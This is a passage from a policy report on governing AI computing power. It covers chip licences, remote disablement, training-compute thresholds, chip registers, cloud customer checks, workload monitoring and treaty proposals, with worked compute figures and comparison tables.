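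Nvidia's record supports Reber's practical point better than his principle. The company has sold software that slows down without a licence, and its mining limit restricted cards that customers owned. In March 2021 it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia, stole certificates it had used to sign software, and demanded that it drop the limit altogether. Government departments are not secure either. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would be the obvious one to hold the chip keys.

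Requiring several signatures would make such a theft much harder to exploit, but it would do less to protect against mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A defect in a licence check could similarly stop every new accelerator in the world within one renewal period. The authority could reduce that risk by staggering the expiry dates and introducing changes on a few thousand chips first. The remaining risk would be hard to justify for chips in hospitals or power grids whose owners nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

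### Foreign buyers and the power of the key-holder

Foreign customers also worry that holding the key would give the US government power over their data centres. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, and that many states will find such a concentration of power unacceptable. China's questions to Nvidia about backdoors were an early sign of that resistance.

The requests could also cause suspicion. Petrie estimates that each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data, though 10,000 blocks with a 128-bit number each would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny, but operators of the most secure data centres allow no outgoing data at all, and they would have to make sure that the message contained only random numbers.

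Whether customers accept the feature will depend on what they could buy without it. A Malaysian company that would otherwise wait months for an export licence may prefer a locked chip to none, but a German company that can already buy an unlocked H100 would gain nothing and lose some freedom. BIS would therefore do best to offer easier export terms in exchange for accepting the check. Petrie saw a similar incentive for manufacturers in 2024, since the check might let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to turn away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that getting chipmakers to participate is harder than the engineering, and suggests that they would prefer one international standard to several national ones.

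Governments could also share the keys. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring signatures from all or most of a group of states, which would stop any one of them from approving its own developers in secret. If every state had to sign, each could shut down the others' chips by refusing. Accepting a signature from any one state would prevent this, but every developer would then need to satisfy only the least careful government.

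American developers also have reason to worry about whoever holds the keys. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed a formal letter to take two Anthropic models off the market, which the company could publish and its customers could challenge. With offline licensing, officials could stop a developer's research and products by leaving a licence request unanswered. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system to control computing would have significant potential for abuse. They note that chips could instead prove how their owners used them, without being able to block that use, and that this would give governments no new means of coercion. Such proof is the better choice if the purpose is to discover violations. The power to block use is worth its dangers only against owners who wouldn't be deterred by discovery, such as smugglers or a developer prepared to break the law for a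 decisive lead.

### Chips already in use

Accelerators sold before the lock is ready would also lack it. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research institute Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Hardware blocks can't be added to these chips. Some might fit inside a sealed enclosure, but nobody has measured what that would cost.

A firmware update could add licence checks to more chips. Petrie concluded from public documents in 2024 that the H100 already had all the security features he considered necessary, including a way to reject old firmware once the owner has installed a newer version. But the owner has to install the update first, and few would choose to restrict their own chips. A government could offer easier terms on future purchases in exchange, and a chipmaker could make the update a condition of its warranty. Hiding the check in a routine update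 would risk lawsuits. Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle claims that its updates had secretly slowed older iPhones, and an owner of 10,000 accelerators could claim far more than an owner of one phone.

A government could otherwise wait for the old chips to become obsolete. For frontier training, this would take about three to four years if the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and longer if growth slows. Old chips would remain useful for running models long after that. Their resale value would probably rise once Congress announced a date for the new requirement, and the developers most eager to avoid a lock would have a strong reason to stockpile them before it took effect.

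## Chip licences beside other rules on computing power

A chip licence, whether enforced by officials or by the chips themselves, would have to work alongside other rules on frontier AI. The EU and three American states have already passed laws on frontier models. Researchers and members of Congress have also proposed permits for training runs, registers of chips, checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads, and treaties. Some of these would achieve much of what a chip licence would, at a lower cost. Others would hardly work unless a government at least knew where the chips were.

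### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold applies extra rules to a model once its training has taken more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act sets the number at 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models trained with less computing. The threshold differs from a licence because the developer can continue training during this process.

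California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's RAISE Act, which uses much the same definitions, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None appears to require developers to get permission to train a model.

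California's strictest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A federal draft from June 2026 used the same test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A new laboratory with rich investors and no product could therefore buy 100,000 H100s and avoid those duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A threshold based on chips would cover such a company from the day the chips arrived.

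Chip records could also make training thresholds easier to enforce, since regulators now depend on developers' own figures. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed for 90 days can perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. A regulator that knows how many chips each developer has can work out which developers could have crossed a threshold and question only them. The records wouldn't show whether a developer had crossed it. A register of chips would supply the same information without requiring licences.

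### A cluster's speed and a model's training

Chip thresholds and training thresholds measure different things. TPP measures how fast a cluster can calculate at its peak, while a training threshold counts the operations that a run has performed. The number of operations *F* in a run of *t* seconds is

$$F = u \times \frac{P}{b} \times 10^{12} \times t$$

where *P* is the cluster's total TPP, *b* is the bit length of its arithmetic, and *u* is the share of peak speed that it achieves. BIS's limit for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 16 bits and 40 per cent of peak speed, that gives

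$$0.4 \times \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} \times 10^{12} = 3 \times 10^{17}$$

operations a second. A cluster at the limit would therefore perform 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, and would reach 10<sup>25</sup> only after about 386 days.

| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
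| 12 million TPP (BIS's 2026 limit) | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 158 million TPP (10,000 H100s) | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1.6 billion TPP (reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110) | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures assume that every chip works on one run without a break, using 16-bit arithmetic. The choice of arithmetic matters because TPP weights each operation by its bit length and the AI Act doesn't. A developer that trained at 8 bits could get twice as many operations from the same TPP. At the same share of peak speed, it would pass the EU's threshold in 193 days.

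Executive Order 14110's reporting thresholds for clusters and models corresponded, since a cluster that had to be reported could train a model that had to be reported (more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for most models) in about a month. BIS's limit is more than 130 times lower than the order's cluster threshold and doesn't correspond to any training threshold in force.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule combined the two kinds of threshold less well. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) explains. It would also have limited most countries to 790 million TPP, or nearly 50,000 H100s, through 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. A country that put its whole allowance into one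 cluster could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 59 days. The cap would therefore have held a country back from that threshold only if its chips had been split among many owners.

Each kind of threshold misses cases that the other covers. BIS's limit doesn't affect a Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for 13 months, though a model trained on them for that long would cross the AI Act's threshold. The AI Act's threshold doesn't affect a company that uses 100,000 chips to do many smaller training runs or to run thousands of copies of a model someone else trained. Neither would stop a developer from making a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers.

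### Permits for models and training runs

A training licence would require approval before a developer starts a large training run, and a model licence would require approval before it releases a model. Under the full system LawAI describes, a developer would need both as well as a chip licence.

Congress has been more interested in permits for models than in permits for chips. The MONITOR Act would license model releases, while the SAFE AI Act could affect chips indirectly. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is presumably one of those inputs, so CAISI might be able to cap the size of one company's training cluster without a general chip licence. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

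The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a developer's training. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each cost $4.8 million a day, so a developer close to finishing an important run might accept the daily fine for a single violation as a moderate extra expense.

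A chip licence would add leverage in such a case, because the government could withhold the next generation of chips. But it would duplicate the training licence if officials examined the developer's safety plans before it bought the chips and again before the training run. The plans would probably be vague at the time of purchase, since a developer orders chips many months before it knows exactly which model it will train on them.

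### Registers of chips and developers

The FRONTIER Act would also create a public federal register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That register would leave out a cloud company that owned 200,000 accelerators but trained no models itself. A chip register would list the company's hardware but wouldn't identify the customers who trained models on it.

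A chip register would tell officials more about where chips are than about who the biggest owners are, because most chips can already be traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI did this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. It located the buildings for only about 3 million chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

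Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, while only three include export controls on AI chips. Licensing would produce a register as a by-product, but a government could create one without the power to refuse anyone a licence. That power would matter most if owners filed false reports, which a government would be unlikely to discover without inspections.

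### Checks on cloud customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require a cloud provider to identify its customers, their owners and their intended use of the computing power. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied to foreign customers of American clouds. BIS's remote-access rule now has a similar effect abroad. According to National Law Review, a seller that ships without a licence must tell the data centre to follow BIS's KYC guidance and warn it that serving restricted customers later would need BIS's approval. BIS has used chip export licensing to impose customer checks that no American cloud statute requires.

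Ansari describes a more general scheme proposed by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. Reaching the EU's threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, so a provider required to report customers at half the threshold would do so at 3.5 million.

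The obvious way for a customer to evade the scheme is to divide its work among providers. A customer that used 2.4 million H100-hours at each of three providers would pass 7 million in total without any provider noticing. A regulator could combine the providers' figures, but it would then hold a record of how much computing every large customer used. A developer with its own data centre would not appear in those figures.

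Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective. These checks can expose a buyer's hidden owners before a sale, but they can't show what happens afterwards. To find that out, Avellar and Grunewald suggest "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor would examine how much capacity a provider had supplied to each customer. They also rate these audits as moderately effective but consider them more intrusive, and nobody yet uses them for export controls. BIS could accredit private auditors to reduce the work for its own staff. It would probably need to, since Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 wouldn't make up its shortage of resources.

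### Monitoring what the chips do

Enforcing a licence that allowed some uses and forbade others would require a way to tell them apart. According to Ansari, the software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy measured power consumption and network traffic across the cluster, and how busy the accelerator and its memory were inside each machine. The researchers tested it on ten kinds of model.

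Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms if the forbidden activity were rare. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software was right 95 per cent of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag 95 of the forbidden runs and 495 permitted jobs. About five in six alarms would be false. The tests measured how well the software distinguished training from other work, and distinguishing a forbidden training run from a permitted one would probably be harder.

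Electricity use is easier to observe but reveals less. At full power, 760 H100 chips would use about 12,800 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 400 American homes. A meter could detect that load, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. High power use is therefore better treated as a reason to ask an operator for its records than as proof of a violation, and a chip licence could require the operator to keep those records.

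### Treaties on chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. The agreement would turn export licensing from an American policy into a shared rule with published conditions.

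The agreement's main difficulty is that the leading countries may not qualify or may not need to. American developers, too, import most of their chips from Taiwan, but the United States has no federal law on frontier models for an agency to certify. China makes some of its own chips and could refuse to join. The agreement would most benefit middle-sized countries that now depend on BIS's discretion, if the chip-producing countries accepted limits on themselves.

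*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop all training above a threshold. The proposal combines restrictions built into chips, such as offline licensing and a cap on operations, with records of who holds each chip and legal limits on exports and production. The paper mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible initial ceiling. That would in effect halt frontier training, because it would rule out new models trained on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

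Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold to tests of a model's abilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would still use tests to adjust the threshold. Whenever a model achieved a given score with less computing than before, experts could lower the threshold, with a margin for error. This is a sensible use of imperfect tests, but the threshold would be too high if developers kept their efficiency gains secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that neither the hardware nor the political will exists yet.

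FlexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor, could help countries trust one another's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements that only verify how countries use their chips from agreements in which the chips enforce shared rules. If two rival blocs didn't trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, data centres and older chips that lack the processor.

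Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished chips apart. If they examined one in every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of *n* altered chips would be

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

If random sampling has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single altered chip, it has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 and an over 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of 10,000. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore be much better for enforcing a treaty against secret clusters than for preventing the theft of model weights.

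Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement that would fail as the computing needed for a violation fell. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but a cluster at BIS's limit has less than a tenth as many chips. A treaty with a threshold that low would have to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors would struggle to find them later. A chip licence would help most here, by keeping new chips from unknown owners, but it would do little about the millions already sold.

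### One training run at home and abroad

To see how these rules would work together, suppose an American developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 H100s, which would take about 88 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Suppose also that Congress has passed the MONITOR Act and created a domestic BIS licence for clusters above 158 million TPP and a CAISI approval for very large training runs. The developer can either build a data centre in Texas or rent from a Malaysian company that doesn't have the chips yet.

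| Stage | Own data centre in Texas | Rented in Malaysia | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the data centre | Domestic licence from BIS | Export licence from BIS, for which the seller applies | Domestic licence invented; export licence in force |
| Access to the cluster | Covered by the domestic licence | Operator's consent after a customer check; domestic licence from BIS if it covers chips rented abroad | Customer checks in force; licence invented |
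| Start of training | Approval from CAISI | Approval from CAISI, if the law applies to American companies abroad | Invented |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notice to the European Commission if the model will be sold in the EU | The same | In force |
| American release | Approval from the MONITOR Act's regulator; a published report under California law | The same | Approval proposed; report in force |
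| European release | No prior permission, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The same | In force |

In Texas, the most expensive disagreement would be between BIS and CAISI. BIS might license the cluster after checking its owners and security, and CAISI might refuse the training run a year later. The developer would have $2.5 billion worth of chips and no permission to use them as planned. It could run smaller jobs or rent out the chips, but it would probably have raised the money for them by promising a new model. If CAISI approved a run but BIS had refused to license the chips, the developer could not use the approval.

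BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could settle the matter. This would be quick but would give one official power over both hardware and models. The department's June 2026 action against Anthropic is a reason for caution, because members of Congress had to ask, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, what standards and evidence it had used. A better law would confine BIS to ownership and security, leave safety to CAISI, and make each office accept the other's findings unless something had changed.

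The other disagreements would arise when a model is released. Federal approval wouldn't satisfy California if the developer's published report was false. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced state laws on frontier safety (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws. But by December, none of the three main frontier bills would have displaced stronger state laws. The European Commission could also restrict a model in Europe after American officials had approved it.

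In Malaysia, the developer would depend on permissions that others apply for. The chip seller needs BIS's approval because the operator is Malaysian, even though the operator's customer, the developer, is American. The developer has to rely on the seller and the operator to make its case. The operator can also refuse the developer, which has no right of appeal. The disclosure law that Malaysia's government plans would let officials demand information about the chips and electricity, but not refuse the project.

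A more awkward conflict could arise if, after release, the developer provided the model to a Chinese company. BIS's remote-access rule might then apply to the cluster in Malaysia, because the rule covers computing used by firms that train or provide models for Chinese companies. The cluster is more than 130 times BIS's limit. CAISI or the MONITOR Act's regulator could therefore approve a model, and its sale to one customer could still put the data centre in breach of export law. The same sale wouldn't bring the cluster under that rule if it were in Texas.

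Developers could also avoid the domestic rules by renting chips abroad. A German data centre with no Chinese customers can generally buy 100,000 H100s without a BIS licence. If Congress licensed only chips inside the United States, an American developer could rent that cluster to train its model and would not need American approval until it released the model. To prevent this, the statute would have to count all the chips that an American company owned or rented worldwide, and foreign providers would have little reason to help BIS enforce it.

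### Three ways to combine the rules

Governments don't need every one of these permissions. The main choice is whether to control chips, models or customers most tightly.

| | Chip licence with light model rules | Model licence with a chip register | Customer checks without chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All large clusters, whatever they are used for | Frontier models, with a list of the clusters that could train them | Rented computing only |
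| Cost | Possible delays for every large buyer | Detailed reviews for a few developers, and paperwork for chip owners | Mostly staff and records at cloud providers |
| Privacy | Officials learn who owns large clusters | Assessors see models and trade secrets | Providers collect customers' identities and usage |
| Evasion | Smuggling, older chips, better algorithms | Secret runs and false reports | Buying chips, or splitting work among providers |
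| Legal risk | Needs a clear statute; owners may claim compensation | Needs a clear statute; developers may claim free speech | Lower, but foreign providers may be out of reach |

Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal comes closest to putting chip licences first. It includes export controls, offline licensing and customer checks, but not approval of individual training runs, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. This approach is attractive because a developer can't ignore a rule if it never gets the chips. But officials would have to review many clusters that pose little danger, and a company could still train a dangerous model once it had its licence.

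Rules that require approval of training runs and registration of chips have wider support. Four of the eight treaty proposals include both, and two of those, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, would also license developers or users. The MONITOR Act would license the release of models but, judging by published accounts, wouldn't create a chip register. Belfield combines regulation of models within each country with control of chips between countries.

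No prominent proposal relies on customer checks alone. Egan and Heim come nearest, but they intended their scheme to make export controls more precise, not to replace them. Alone, it would miss many of the companies that matter most, since Google, Meta and others train models in their own data centres. Customer checks are still worth adding to either of the other arrangements, because they are fairly cheap and cover developers that never buy chips.

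For American developers working in the United States, a model licence with a chip register looks like the best of the three options, if a permit is necessary. It would put the detailed review closest to the possible harm, and the register would help officials notice a developer that hadn't applied for a licence. Hospitals and most cloud companies would only have to file a form, not wait for a decision. The licence would pose a free-speech risk, but deadlines and quick judicial review would probably make it manageable. Evidence of hidden clusters or unapproved training would change this judgement.

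For chips sent abroad, the order should be reversed. The United States can't effectively license every foreign developer's training runs, but it can often control the hardware they need. Congress also seems readier to act on chip exports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests that legislators might restrict them before the session ends, while divided government makes the timing of laws on frontier models uncertain. The United States could therefore tighten its export licences for chips well before it decides what permission, if any, a developer needs at home.
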